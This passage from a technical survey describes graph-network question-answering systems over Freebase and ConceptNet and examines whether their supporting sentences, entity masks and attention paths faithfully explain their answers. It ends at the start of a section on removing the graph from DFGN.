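Researchers have built two kinds of question-answering system with graph networks. For questions answered from Freebase, a graph network scores the nodes of the graph, and the system returns the highest-scoring node as its answer. For multiple-choice questions, a text encoder reads the question with one of the choices, a graph network processes related facts from ConceptNet, and a small classifier combines the two outputs into a score for that choice. This difference affects how faithful an explanation taken from the graph can be, because a Freebase system cannot answer without its graph network, while the text encoder in a multiple-choice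 system may determine the answer alone.

### Cutting out a subgraph

The part of Freebase used for WebQSP holds 164.6 million facts about 24.9 million entities, too many to process for every question. A system therefore links the names in the question to nodes, known as *seed entities*, and extracts the part of the graph around them. *Open Domain Question Answering Using Early Fusion of Knowledge Bases and Text* (Sun, Dhingra and colleagues, 2018) describes GraftNet, a system that selects this part of the graph with personalized PageRank. This method simulates a random walk that follows edges but keeps returning to the seeds, and it ranks entities by how often the walk visits them. In GraftNet, the walk is more likely to follow edges whose relation names resemble the question.

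*Improving Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering by Learning Intermediate Supervision Signals* (He, Lan and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar method and keeps up to 2,000 entities per question. The resulting subgraphs contain at least one correct answer for 94.9% of the questions in WebQSP but only 79.3% of those in ComplexWebQuestions. A graph network given these subgraphs cannot find the answer to the remaining fifth of ComplexWebQuestions, because it is not in the network's input.

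### Matching relations to the question

Mavromatis and Karypis (2024), in *GNN-RAG*, give a general form of the update that these systems use:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \psi\left(h_v^{(k-1)},\; \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \omega(q, r_{u,v}) \cdot m_{u,v}^{(k)}\right)$$

The new element is the question-relation weight $\omega(q, r)$, which measures how relevant relation $r$ is to question $q$. For "Who is the director of Pulp Fiction?", the weight should be high for "directed by" and low for "release year". The function $\psi$ combines the weighted messages with the node's old vector.

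Mavromatis and Karypis prove that, under mild assumptions, a network that gives weight 1 to every necessary fact and 0 to every other fact computes what it would compute on the necessary facts alone. Often no such weights exist, because the weight $\omega$ depends only on the question and the relation. For the question "Which person directed the movies starring John Krasinski?", the weight for "directed by" is the same for Krasinski's films as for every other film in the subgraph. The network therefore needs another way to start at Krasinski and stay on his films.

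GraftNet does this by giving each node a score that spreads outward from the seeds:

$$pr_v^{(k)} = (1-\lambda)\, pr_v^{(k-1)} + \lambda \sum_{r}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}_r(v)} \alpha_r^{u}\; pr_u^{(k-1)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_r(v)$ is the set of neighbours with an edge of type $r$ into $v$. The weight $\alpha_r^u$ is GraftNet's version of $\omega$. GraftNet computes it over the edges leaving $u$ with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much of the score moves at each layer. Every node multiplies its messages by its own score, so only the seeds send anything in the first layer.

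Suppose $\lambda$ is one half, Krasinski starts with a score of 1, and, for this question, his edge to a film has a weight of 0.8 and his edge to his birthplace has a weight of 0.2. After one layer, the film has a score of 0.4 and the birthplace 0.1. If the film's "directed by" edge has a weight of 0.9, its director has a score of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.18$ after the second layer. A film with no connection to Krasinski stays at 0 and passes nothing to its neighbors.

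These scores control which nodes send messages, but not which nodes can be chosen as answers. GraftNet computes an entity's new vector from its old vector, the question vector, the incoming messages and any retrieved Wikipedia sentences that mention it. It then gives every node a separate probability of being an answer. A director's node could get a high probability partly because its own vector suits a question about directors, even if no message from Krasinski's node reached it.

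### The Neural State Machine

He and colleagues adapted the Neural State Machine (NSM) from a model that answers questions about images. It turns the question into a series of *instruction vectors*, one for each reasoning step. Each is a weighted average of the question's word vectors. For the Krasinski question, the first instruction should emphasise "starring" and the second "directed". Step $k$ then has four parts:

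$$m_{u,v}^{(k)} = f\left(i^{(k)} \odot W_R\, r_{u,v}\right)$$

$$\tilde{h}_v^{(k)} = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} p_u^{(k-1)}\, m_{u,v}^{(k)}$$

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{FFN}\left([h_v^{(k-1)}; \tilde{h}_v^{(k)}]\right)$$

$$p^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}_v\left(w^{\top} h_v^{(k)}\right)$$

The first line compares the instruction $i^{(k)}$ with the vector of the relation $r_{u,v}$, using a learned matrix $W_R$ and a simple nonlinear function $f$. The second adds up the results, each weighted by the sender's probability from the previous step. The third combines this sum with the node's old vector in a small neural network (FFN). The last line uses a learned vector $w$ to turn all the node vectors into one probability distribution over the entities. The answer is the entity with the highest probability after the final step.

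The message in the first line contains the relation and the instruction but not the sender's vector, so a node passes on only its probability about itself. If a film has a probability near zero after the first step, it contributes almost nothing to its director in the second step. A list of the most likely entities at each step therefore shows quantities that the network uses to compute the next step.

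NSM also builds an entity's starting vector only from the relations around it, so that vector, unlike DFGN's, contains nothing about the question. The list is still an incomplete account of NSM, because each entity's probability also depends on its previous vector.

### Learning the steps from answers alone

These systems train only on questions and their answers, not on WebQSP's formal queries. NSM's training compares the final distribution with one that divides the probability equally among the correct answers, so any route that ends at those answers satisfies it. In an example from He et al., a question asks about the types of films starring actors from *The Nine Lives of Fritz the Cat*, and a route through a director instead of an actor can reach the same correct genre.

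To supervise the intermediate steps, He and colleagues train a second network, the *teacher*. During training both the seeds and the answers are known, so the teacher can search forward from the seeds and backward from the answers. With $n$ steps in total, the entities that the forward search reaches at step $k$ should match those that the backward search reaches at step $n-k$. The teacher minimises

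$$\mathcal{L}_t = \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_b + \lambda_c \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_{JS}\left(p_f^{(k)},\, p_b^{(n-k)}\right)$$

The terms $\mathcal{L}_f$ and $\mathcal{L}_b$ penalise a search that ends at the wrong entities, and $D_{JS}$ measures how much the two intermediate distributions differ. The ordinary NSM then serves as the *student* and learns to match both the final answer and, at each step, the average of the teacher's two distributions.

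One test question asks for the types of movies written by the screenwriter of *The Music Lovers*. Without the teacher, NSM's first step split its probability between the screenwriter, Melvyn Bragg (0.51), and the director, Ken Russell (0.48), and the model answered "Drama". The teacher assigned Bragg 0.99, and after learning from it, the student gave the correct answer, "War".

He et al. also checked the steps on MetaQA, a set of questions about films. The questions were generated from templates, so the intended intermediate entities are known. On three-hop questions, NSM's top answer was correct 98.9% of the time with or without a teacher. But only 61.0% of the entities the student selected at the first hop were on the intended route, compared with 99.9% for the best teacher. That teacher found slightly fewer of the intended entities, 56.0% against the student's 60.6%.

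A right answer is thus weak evidence that a model took the intended route. But the 61.0% figure, like the supporting-fact scores on HotpotQA, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. A display that includes Ken Russell may still be faithful, since the network may have used that entity.

The teacher has no labelled paths either. It can discourage the route through directors only because directors tend to lead forward to films that the backward search does not reach. On WebQSP, the teacher raised the share of correct top answers from 68.7% to 74.3%. When He and colleagues removed the term that makes the two searches agree, the share was still 73.0%, so most of the gain remained.

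### Running every instruction at every layer

NSM carries out its instructions in a fixed order, and a wrong order can lead it away from the answer. *ReaRev* (Mavromatis and Karypis, 2022) instead applies all the instructions at once in each layer and combines the results with a learned matrix. After a few layers, it uses the vectors of the seed entities to revise the instructions. It then starts again from the seeds, keeping the node vectors it has computed so far. Each round is called a *stage*.

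| System | WebQSP, top answer correct (%) | ComplexWebQuestions, top answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GraftNet | 66.7 | 32.8 |
| NSM | 68.7 | 47.6 |
| NSM with teacher | 74.3 | 48.8 |
| ReaRev | 76.4 | 52.9 |

On ComplexWebQuestions, ReaRev lost 4.7 points when it used a fixed order and 2.4 points when it did not revise its instructions.

Another experiment limited ReaRev to two layers and tested it on MetaQA's three-hop questions. It answered 84.5% to 88.9% of them correctly with four stages, depending on the number of instructions, and about 98.7% with five. When asked who wrote movies that share directors with *The Comebacks*, ReaRev answered "2007" after three stages, named one of the two correct writers after four, and gave both equal probability after five.

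Two layers are enough for ReaRev to handle three hops because its node vectors carry information from one stage to the next. This also makes its intermediate probabilities harder to interpret than NSM's. In a late stage, the first layer may already assign a high probability to an entity several edges from the seed, so the top entities from each layer may not form a path.

### Schema graphs for multiple-choice questions

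For CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, a system compares answer choices instead of searching for a node. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Where do adults use glue sticks?", with the choices "classroom", "office" and "desk drawer". For each choice, the system retrieves a separate piece of ConceptNet, called a *schema graph*. For "office", it looks for chains of facts linking that choice to the concepts in the question, such as "adult" and "glue stick".

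Retrieval begins by matching words to concepts, which brings in irrelevant ones. In "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?", exact matching also picks up the concept "sort". KagNet then finds paths of up to three hops between question concepts and answer concepts. It scores each fact on a path with TransE, a method that represents entities and relations as vectors, and multiplies these scores to get a score for the path. It drops the low-scoring paths and keeps about 67% of all the paths it found. These steps don't account for the word "not", so a question and its negation can have the same schema graph.

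The graphs for different answer choices have different shapes, and a graph's shape is a clue to whether its choice is correct. Lin and colleagues note that short, dense connections between question and answer concepts could make a choice more plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues later outperformed these graph networks with a model that does little more than count edges (*GNN is a Counter?*, 2021).

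### KagNet encodes paths

KagNet first runs a graph network over the schema graph, ignoring the relation names, to adjust each concept's vector to its neighbours. A recurrent network (LSTM) then reads each path fact by fact, relations included, and produces a vector for it. Meanwhile BERT reads the question and the choice and produces a text vector $s$. For question concept $i$ and answer concept $j$, KagNet computes

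$$T_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([s;\, c_i;\, c_j]) \qquad g = \sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij}\, [\hat{R}_{ij};\, T_{ij}]$$

where MLP is a small neural network and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the concept vectors. $\hat{R}_{ij}$ is a weighted average of the path vectors between the two concepts, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the weight of the pair. Both sets of weights depend on the text. A classifier then scores the choice from $g$ alone.

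Half of each term in $g$, nominally the graph's vector, is $T_{ij}$, which comes from the text vector and needs no path. For the few pairs without a path, KagNet fills $\hat{R}_{ij}$ with random numbers, so only $T_{ij}$ is informative. KagNet improved on BERT by 2.2 points on CommonsenseQA's official test (58.9% against 56.7%). When Lin and colleagues used text vectors from RoBERTa instead, the improvement on the development questions was only 0.09 points.

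### MHGRN passes messages along whole paths

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, which makes it expensive to encode them one by one. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, present the multi-hop graph relation network (MHGRN), which avoids this cost. Its schema graph includes every concept on a two-hop path between mentioned concepts, without pruning. Within a single layer, each node receives messages along all paths of up to $K$ edges. Leaving out some padding matrices, the messages over $k$-edge paths add up to

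$$z_i^{k} = \sum_{(j, r_1, \dots, r_k, i)} \frac{\alpha(j, r_1, \dots, r_k, i)}{d_i^k}\; W_{r_k}^{k} \cdots W_{r_1}^{1}\, x_j$$

The network multiplies $x_j$, the vector of the concept at the start of the path, by one learned matrix for each relation along the path, and $d_i^k$ normalises the weights $\alpha$. The text vector $s$ helps to set each $\alpha$ and also determines how much weight the node gives to paths of each length. A separate term scores each pair of consecutive relations, so that the network can give less weight to illogical sequences such as "AtLocation" followed by "CapableOf". Dynamic programming reuses partial sums, which keeps the amount of computation proportional to $K$.

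One of Feng and colleagues' paths runs from "child" through "AtLocation" to "classroom", and from there through "Synonym" to "schoolroom". The message to "schoolroom" combines the vector for "child" with the matrices for the two relations. The vector for "classroom" affects neither the message nor its weight $\alpha$, which depends on the relations, the text, and whether the end concepts come from the question or the answer. Any other concept linking "child" and "schoolroom" by the same two relations would contribute an identical message. A displayed path names the middle concept, but this layer uses only the existence of a connection through those relations.

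MHGRN then pools the vectors of the answer concepts into a graph vector $g$ and scores the choice as $\mathrm{MLP}([s; g])$.

### QA-GNN puts the question in the graph

Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, object that in KagNet and MHGRN the representations of the text and the graph never update each other. Their system, QA-GNN, starts with the same kind of schema graph as MHGRN. It uses RoBERTa to score how likely each concept's name is, given the question and the choice, and keeps the 200 highest-scoring concepts. It then adds a *context node*, whose starting vector is RoBERTa's encoding of the question and the choice, and connects it to every concept mentioned in either.

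The context node sends and receives messages like any other node, with attention weights that depend on node types, relations and the relevance scores. Yasunaga and colleagues found five layers to work best. They suggest that this lets information leave the context node, take three steps between concepts and return. The final score is

$$p(a \mid q) \propto \exp\left(\mathrm{MLP}(z^{\mathrm{LM}},\, z^{\mathrm{GNN}},\, g)\right)$$

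where $z^{\mathrm{LM}}$ is RoBERTa's original text vector, $z^{\mathrm{GNN}}$ is the context node's vector after the last layer, and $g$ pools the concept vectors.

On a test portion of CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa alone had an accuracy of 68.7%. With RoBERTa as their text encoder, KagNet reached 69.0%, MHGRN 71.1% and QA-GNN 73.4%. On questions with negation words, QA-GNN scored 58.8% and RoBERTa alone 54.2%. Removing the edges between the context node and the concepts lowered QA-GNN's score to 55.1%, so passing messages between them seems to help with negation. On OpenBookQA, QA-GNN beat RoBERTa alone by 3 points, but results varied by more than 2 points between runs.

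### Where text information enters

In all three systems the text encoder reads the question and the choice first. Its output then reaches the final score by several routes:

| Stage | KagNet | MHGRN | QA-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the schema graph | word matching only | word matching only | word matching, then RoBERTa's relevance scores |
| Starting vectors | no question text | no question text | text vector in the context node |
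| Weighting messages or paths | text weights paths and concept pairs | text weights relation sequences and path lengths | relevance scores and node vectors set the attention |
| Content of messages | no question text | no question text | text spreads from the context node |
| Making the graph vector | text becomes part of it | text guides the pooling | text guides the pooling |
| Final classifier | text inside the graph vector | text vector directly | text vector directly, and through the context node |

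Aglionby and Teufel argue that any explanation from the graph encoder is incomplete because the text encoder feeds directly into the classifier and can contribute facts that appear on no edge. Training does nothing to prevent this, since MHGRN and QA-GNN train both encoders together to raise the score of the right choice, whichever encoder supplies the evidence. When Aglionby and Teufel gave the models schema graphs from other questions, accuracy hardly changed.

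The graph encoder needs a text vector to represent the question, but that vector can also carry the text encoder's assessment of an answer. In MHGRN's graph encoder, text can only change the weights of relation sequences, so a display of paths could in principle reflect its influence. In QA-GNN, text becomes part of the concept vectors. After one layer, the vector for "glue stick" may contain RoBERTa's assessment of "office", and an attention weight on an edge from "glue stick" does not show whether the message carried information about glue sticks or that assessment.

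### A test with logical queries

These text routes do not mean that a graph network is unable to follow several steps. Yasunaga and colleagues ran a pilot study in which QA-GNN learned to carry out logical queries on FB15k, a set of facts from Freebase. One example asks for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup:

$$V_? \,.\; \exists V : \mathrm{Located}(\mathrm{Europe}, V) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{Held}(\mathrm{World\ Cup}, V) \wedge \mathrm{President}(V, V_?)$$

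The query requires finding a set of countries $V$, removing some of them, and then finding the presidents $V_?$ of those that remain. QA-GNN had a correct answer in its top three for 40% of the queries, compared with 15% for a language model without a graph network.

The result is evidence that a graph network can learn to answer multi-step queries, though it still failed on most of them. The language model had no graph to consult, so any difference between the two could come from access to the facts rather than the ability to chain them. The study also scored only the answers, so it doesn't show whether the network went from Europe to the countries and then to their presidents. A logical query also states each relation, while a CommonsenseQA question leaves the relations unstated and is answered with the help of a text encoder that may not need them.

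## What these models offer as their explanation

A correct answer does not reveal how a network reached it, so these systems also produce something readers can inspect. Some select supporting sentences with a separate output. Others display masks over entities, the graph the system built while reading, or a path of high attention weights. These displays differ in how closely they are tied to the answer. A separate output may have no effect on the answer. An attention weight multiplies a message that the network sends, but even a number the network uses can give a misleading picture of why it chose an answer.

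### Supporting sentences

Tu and colleagues call SAE interpretable because it gives supporting sentences along with each answer. In both SAE and HGN, a small classifier trained on the sentences that HotpotQA's annotators marked gives each sentence node a probability of being a supporting fact. A separate output with its own labels predicts the answer span, and training minimises a weighted sum of the errors. A model can lower that sum by learning which sentences annotators tend to mark, whether or not it uses those sentences to answer.

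In SAE, the answer partly shapes the explanation, since the span prediction helps to form the sentence vectors. Tu and colleagues chose this direction because the sentence containing the answer always counts as evidence, but not every evidence sentence contains the answer. This helps the classifier find the right sentences, but it resembles looking for support after settling on an answer.

HotpotQA's *supporting-fact* scores compare the selected sentences with the marked ones. Precision is the share of selected sentences that annotators marked, recall is the share of marked sentences that the system selected, and F1 combines the two. Exact match requires the same set of sentences. The *joint* scores multiply the results for the answer and the sentences:

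$$P_{\text{joint}} = P_{\text{ans}} P_{\text{sup}} \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{ans}} R_{\text{sup}} \qquad F1_{\text{joint}} = \frac{2\,P_{\text{joint}} R_{\text{joint}}}{P_{\text{joint}} + R_{\text{joint}}}$$

Fang and colleagues report that, on the test set, HGN gave exactly the right answer for 69.2% of the questions, exactly the right sentences for 62.8%, and both for 47.1%. If getting the answer right were unrelated to getting the sentences right, HGN would get both right for about 43% of the questions. The small difference could arise just because some questions are easier in both respects. For about 22% of the questions, HGN gave the right answer but chose a different set of sentences from the annotators.

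Joint scores measure how well a system's answer and supporting facts each match the annotations, but not whether one depends on the other. Suppose a system correctly answers "Ohio River" and selects two sentences as support, a correct one about Rand Paul's campaign and an irrelevant one about Louisville. Its supporting-fact precision and recall are both one half, so its joint F1 is 0.5, even though neither sentence mentions the Ohio River.

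The word "faithfulness" also has another meaning in this literature. Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023), in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, add a graph network to a language model that writes out passage titles and key facts before its answer. They report more faithful reasoning paths, meaning paths grounded in the right passages, but a model could name the right passages without having used them.

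### When answers and explanations come apart

*F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) reports two recurring faults in the outputs of two HotpotQA systems that used recurrent networks instead of graph networks. With "silent facts", the answer came from a sentence that the explanation left out. With "unused facts", the explanation included sentences unrelated to the answer, some of which did not mention the entities in the question.

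They also object that F1 penalises good explanations of wrong answers. If a system wrongly answers "Kentucky River" and shows the sentence that led to that answer, a reader can spot the mistake. The supporting-fact score may still be zero, because the annotators marked evidence only for the right answer.

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that need no annotations. The fact-removal score (FARM) deletes up to $k$ selected sentences, runs the same model again and counts how often the answer changes. It then does the same with sentences that the model did not select. The answer-location score (LocA) checks whether the answer lies inside the selected sentences:

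$$\text{FARM}(k) = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(k)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(k)} \qquad \text{LocA} = \frac{I/A}{1 + O/A}$$

Here $c_{\text{rel}}$ is the share of answers that change after deleting selected sentences, and $c_{\text{irr}}$ is the share that change after deleting unselected sentences. $I$ and $O$ count the answers inside and outside the explanation, and $A$ is the total number of answers. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

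They then tried two ways of tying answers to explanations. The first, "select and forget", predicts which sentences are relevant, sets the vectors of the others to zero, and predicts the answer from what remains. The second adds a training penalty that depends on whether the answer is right and whether the explanation matches the annotators'. The table gives all scores as percentages.

| Score | Original model | Select and forget | Penalty | Both |
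|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| Supporting-fact F1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 75.6 | 77.5 |
| Joint F1 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| FARM(4) | 66.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 | 76.6 |
| LocA | 60.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 75.6 |

A ranking by joint F1 would put the original model first, although it has the lowest FARM and LocA scores.

FARM comes closer to testing faithfulness than F1 does, because it changes the input of a frozen model. But these systems copy most answers from the text. If the sentence containing "Ohio River" is deleted, the model can't copy that answer unless the name also appears elsewhere, so FARM could be high even for a model that ignored Rand Paul and picked the only river. Testing the chain would require changing the sentence about the campaign and leaving the sentence about the river in place.

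Select and forget does not fully isolate the answer from the unselected sentences either. Deleting up to four of them still changed 13.9% of its answers, compared with 16.4% for the original model. One likely reason is that recurrent and attention layers encode all the sentences together before the model discards any, so the vector of a kept sentence can contain information from a discarded one. Deleting a sentence may also change which others the model selects.

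Schuff and colleagues also ran a user study with 40 participants. Each participant saw 25 questions with answers and explanations from either one system or the annotators, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants judged correctness more accurately with the new models than with the original, by 10.8% for the penalty and 9.2% for select and forget. They also accepted wrong answers less often.

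The better a model's FARM(4) and LocA scores, the less often participants accepted its wrong answers. Answer F1 ranked the three models in the opposite order. With only three models, however, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six by chance. The study is better evidence that explanations tied to the answer help people catch errors than that these scores predict how much the explanations help.

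### Soft masks read as chains

DFGN's masks take part in the computation, since each one scales the message that an entity sends. Xiao and colleagues claim that the masks "implicitly induce reasoning chains" that can explain the results. To extract a chain, they score every path by multiplying the masks and attention weights along it. In a network with two steps, the path from entity $a$ through $b$ to $c$ has the score

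$$m^{(1)}_a \times \alpha^{(1)}_{a,b} \times m^{(2)}_b \times \alpha^{(2)}_{b,c}$$

where $m$ is a mask, $\alpha$ is an attention weight and the number in brackets is the step.

For the path from Rand Paul through Galt House to Ohio River, this multiplies four values: Rand Paul's mask in the first step, the attention on the edge from Rand Paul to Galt House, Galt House's mask in the second step, and the attention on the edge from Galt House to Ohio River.

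Xiao and colleagues compared the highest-scoring paths with HotpotQA's supporting facts. A path "hits" a supporting sentence if it includes at least one entity in that sentence. Questions had an average of 174.7 two-step paths.

| Number of top paths considered | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with every supporting sentence hit (%) | 7.4 | 15.5 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Average share of supporting sentences hit (%) | 37.3 | 46.1 | 58.4 | 66.4 |

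They concluded that DFGN "can predict reliable information flow", but the numbers offer little support for this. Even with a lenient definition of a hit, the best path covered all the evidence for only 7.4% of the questions analysed. The analysis left out the 31.3% of questions for which some supporting sentence had no recognised entity. Counting those as failures lowers the figure for the best path from 7.4% to about 5%, and the figure for ten paths from 41% to 28%. The analysis also lacks a baseline of randomly chosen paths, which would show how many hits come from the masks and how many from the number of paths.

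Meanwhile, DFGN's answers exactly matched the correct ones on 55.4% of the validation questions. It may often answer without the marked evidence, or the evidence may reach the answer through BERT and the recurrent network that reads the text after each step. The information might also spread over many paths, none of which is representative. Comparing the paths with the annotators' marked sentences cannot distinguish these possibilities, because a path that misses those sentences could still accurately show what DFGN used.

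A path that hits them could just as well come from training. The training penalty pushes the masks towards a search outward from the question, so they would tend to form plausible chains even if the answer did not depend on the masks. Without this penalty, answer F1 fell only from 69.2 to 68.2.

A more direct test would change a mask in the trained network and see whether the answer changes. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which predicts missing facts in a knowledge graph, comes closer to this. It learns a mask over edges, then runs a graph network again with each message scaled by its mask value to see whether the remaining edges still support the prediction. The paper proposes a separate network for this second run, so success shows that the edges contain enough information for the prediction, but not that the original network relied on them.

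### The graph as a record of reading

Ding and colleagues argue that HotpotQA's standard for explanations is too low because its supporting sentences come in no particular order. They claim that CogQA offers "ordered and entity-level explainability", like a person explaining a solution step by step, and that explicit paths let readers check the logic.

The graph accurately records part of what CogQA did, since each edge shows where BERT found the next entity. An edge's clue was an input to the next step of the computation, unlike HGN's supporting sentences.

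The record shows how "Ohio River" became a possible answer, but not why the model selected it. The node's final vector, which determines its score, may depend mainly on what BERT extracted from the last article and little on the path before it. The graph can also contain several possible answers, each with its own path, and the path to a rejected answer can look as logical as the path to the selected one.

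CogQA's supporting sentences show the same gap. The system reports the clue sentences of every node in the graph, including nodes that lead to rejected answers. If the scoring network chose a different answer from the same graph, the reported sentences would stay the same. CogQA scored 57.7 on supporting-fact F1 in the fullwiki setting. That score measures how well the system found the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. It also indirectly reflects training, because Ding and colleagues used the marked sentences to teach BERT which entities to follow.

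### Attention weights traced into paths

Systems that use ConceptNet have no marked sentences to compare with, so their builders turned to attention weights. Lin and colleagues displayed KagNet's most heavily weighted concept pairs and paths, and Feng and colleagues did the same with MHGRN's relation sequences. Yasunaga and colleagues claim that QA-GNN's reasoning processes can be extracted as general subgraphs, not just paths. These researchers illustrated their explanations with example questions. Such examples can show that a path looks sensible, but not that the answer depended on it.

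QA-GNN's weights are also easy to misread. The weights on the messages a node sends, including one to itself, add up to 1. A high weight on the edge from "glue stick" to "office" therefore means that "glue stick" sends much of its output to "office", not that "office" gets most of its information from "glue stick". If a node's messages are all weighted equally, each has a weight of 0.5 when the node has one neighbour and 0.01 when it has 99. Following the highest weights can therefore favour concepts with few neighbours, for reasons unrelated to the question.

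### The dispute over attention

Researchers working on text had already disputed whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models in which a recurrent network encodes the words as vectors, an attention layer weights the vectors, and a final layer makes a prediction from their weighted sum. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

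The first test compared attention with two other measures: the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and the change in output after deleting the word. The tasks included bAbI, a set of short artificial stories with questions that require one, two or three facts, and questions about CNN news articles. The table gives rank correlations with attention, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately.

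| Task | Recurrent model, gradient | Recurrent model, deletion | Simple model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one fact | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three facts | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace suggest that the recurrent network causes the mismatch because it mixes information from many words before the attention layer weights them. Graph networks also mix information, so a high weight on a node's message does not show which node's information matters. The evidence from multi-fact questions is limited, though, because the recurrent model correctly answered only 48% of the two-fact questions and 62% of the three-fact questions.

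The second test kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling them often made little difference to the output. The test also searched, for each example, for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged. In a negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste", but the prediction was just as negative with the attention on "was". In some tasks, such as detecting diabetes from a patient's notes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

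Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the component that computes them, so the weights found separately for each example might be ones that no trained model would produce.

They proposed four tests and applied them to tasks with two possible labels:

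- They fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. On two news datasets, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so attention was barely needed there and could explain little.
- They retrained the model with different random seeds to measure how much attention varies anyway. For some diabetes cases it varied considerably.
- They used the trained weights to guide a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the trained weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights.
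- They trained a whole new model to imitate the original predictions with different attention. It succeeded, but the differences were smaller than those in Jain and Wallace's search. The new weights were also poor guides for the simpler model, which scored only 0.700 on film reviews.

These results weaken the claim that attention is arbitrary, since the trained weights contain useful information about words, but they do not establish that attention is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves confirm that models with similar predictions can have quite different attention, and they warn against treating the weights as the only true explanation.

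Later work complicated the imitation test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a model with very different attention may have found another valid explanation rather than a deceptive one. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention in two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may therefore be harder to manipulate in question answering than in two-label tasks, though another method might succeed.

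### Following attention through the layers

Graph networks with several layers pose a problem that these text models did not, because each edge has a separate weight in every layer. Researchers commonly average an edge's weights over the layers, but Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that this misrepresents how information reaches a particular node.

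Suppose a two-layer network gives the edge from Rand Paul to Galt House a weight of 0.9 in both layers, for an average of 0.9. The second-layer message reaches Galt House too late to affect the node for Ohio River. The first-layer message can continue to Ohio River, but if the edge from Galt House to Ohio River has a weight of only 0.1 in the second layer, little of the message gets through. The contribution of the Rand Paul edge to Ohio River is therefore closer to $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$.

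Shin and colleagues' method, GATT, makes this correction by drawing the computation as a tree. The target node is at the root, the nodes that send to it in the last layer are one level down, and the nodes that send to those are below them. An edge can appear in the tree several times. GATT multiplies its weight at each appearance by all the later weights on the way to the root, then adds up the results. For edge $i \to j$ and target $v$ in a network with $L$ layers, this gives

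$$\phi_{i,j}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \left[A(L)\,A(L-1)\cdots A(m+1)\right]_{v,j}\,\left[A(m)\right]_{j,i}$$

where $A(m)$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $m$. The product before the last factor is the total weight of all routes from $j$ to $v$ through the remaining layers. When $m = L$ there are no remaining layers, and an edge counts only if it ends at $v$.

To test the scores, Shin and colleagues reduced the attention on one edge at a time in a trained network and measured how much the network's confidence in its original prediction fell. They did this for 100 target nodes in each of seven datasets, mostly networks of academic papers, and correlated the drops with the edges' scores. For GAT, a standard graph attention network, the correlations were 0.69 to 0.88 with GATT and 0.05 to 0.37 with averaged attention. Averaging thus obscured much of the relevant information in the raw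 attention.

The correction worked less well for GATv2, a later version with a more flexible attention formula. GATT's scores had correlations between 0.03 and 0.27, and in one case random scores correlated slightly better. GATT's scores were still fairly good at identifying edges that could flip a prediction.

The experiments covered node classification, not question answering. GATT also assumes that the weights along a route represent shares of the information that arrives. This assumption fits GAT better than QA-GNN, because GAT's weights add up to 1 over a node's incoming messages, while QA-GNN's add up to 1 over its outgoing messages. Even a perfect account of QA-GNN's graph encoder would omit the text vector that goes straight to the classifier.

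### What each explanation would need to be faithful

| Explanation | What would have to hold |
|---|---|
| Supporting sentences (SAE, HGN) | The answer depends on the selected sentences and not on the others. For a chain, changing the sentence that links the facts must matter, as well as changing the one that contains the answer. |
| Chains from entity masks (DFGN) | Weakening the displayed entities changes the answer, and the same information does not also reach it through BERT or the recurrent network. |
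| Reading graph (CogQA) | The winning node's score depends on the clues and messages along the displayed path. The graph is already accurate as a record of which articles the system opened and why. |
| Attention paths (KagNet, MHGRN, QA-GNN) | The displayed weights take account of later layers and of what the messages contain, weakening those edges changes the answer, and the text encoder does not determine the answer by itself. |

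## Whether the graph is needed once the language model is fine-tuned

A chain drawn from DFGN's masks can explain an answer only if the graph network contributes something that the text encoder has not already computed. To measure this contribution, Shao and colleagues rebuilt DFGN with a stronger encoder, RoBERTa-large, and trained it with and without the graph.

### Removing the graph from DFGN

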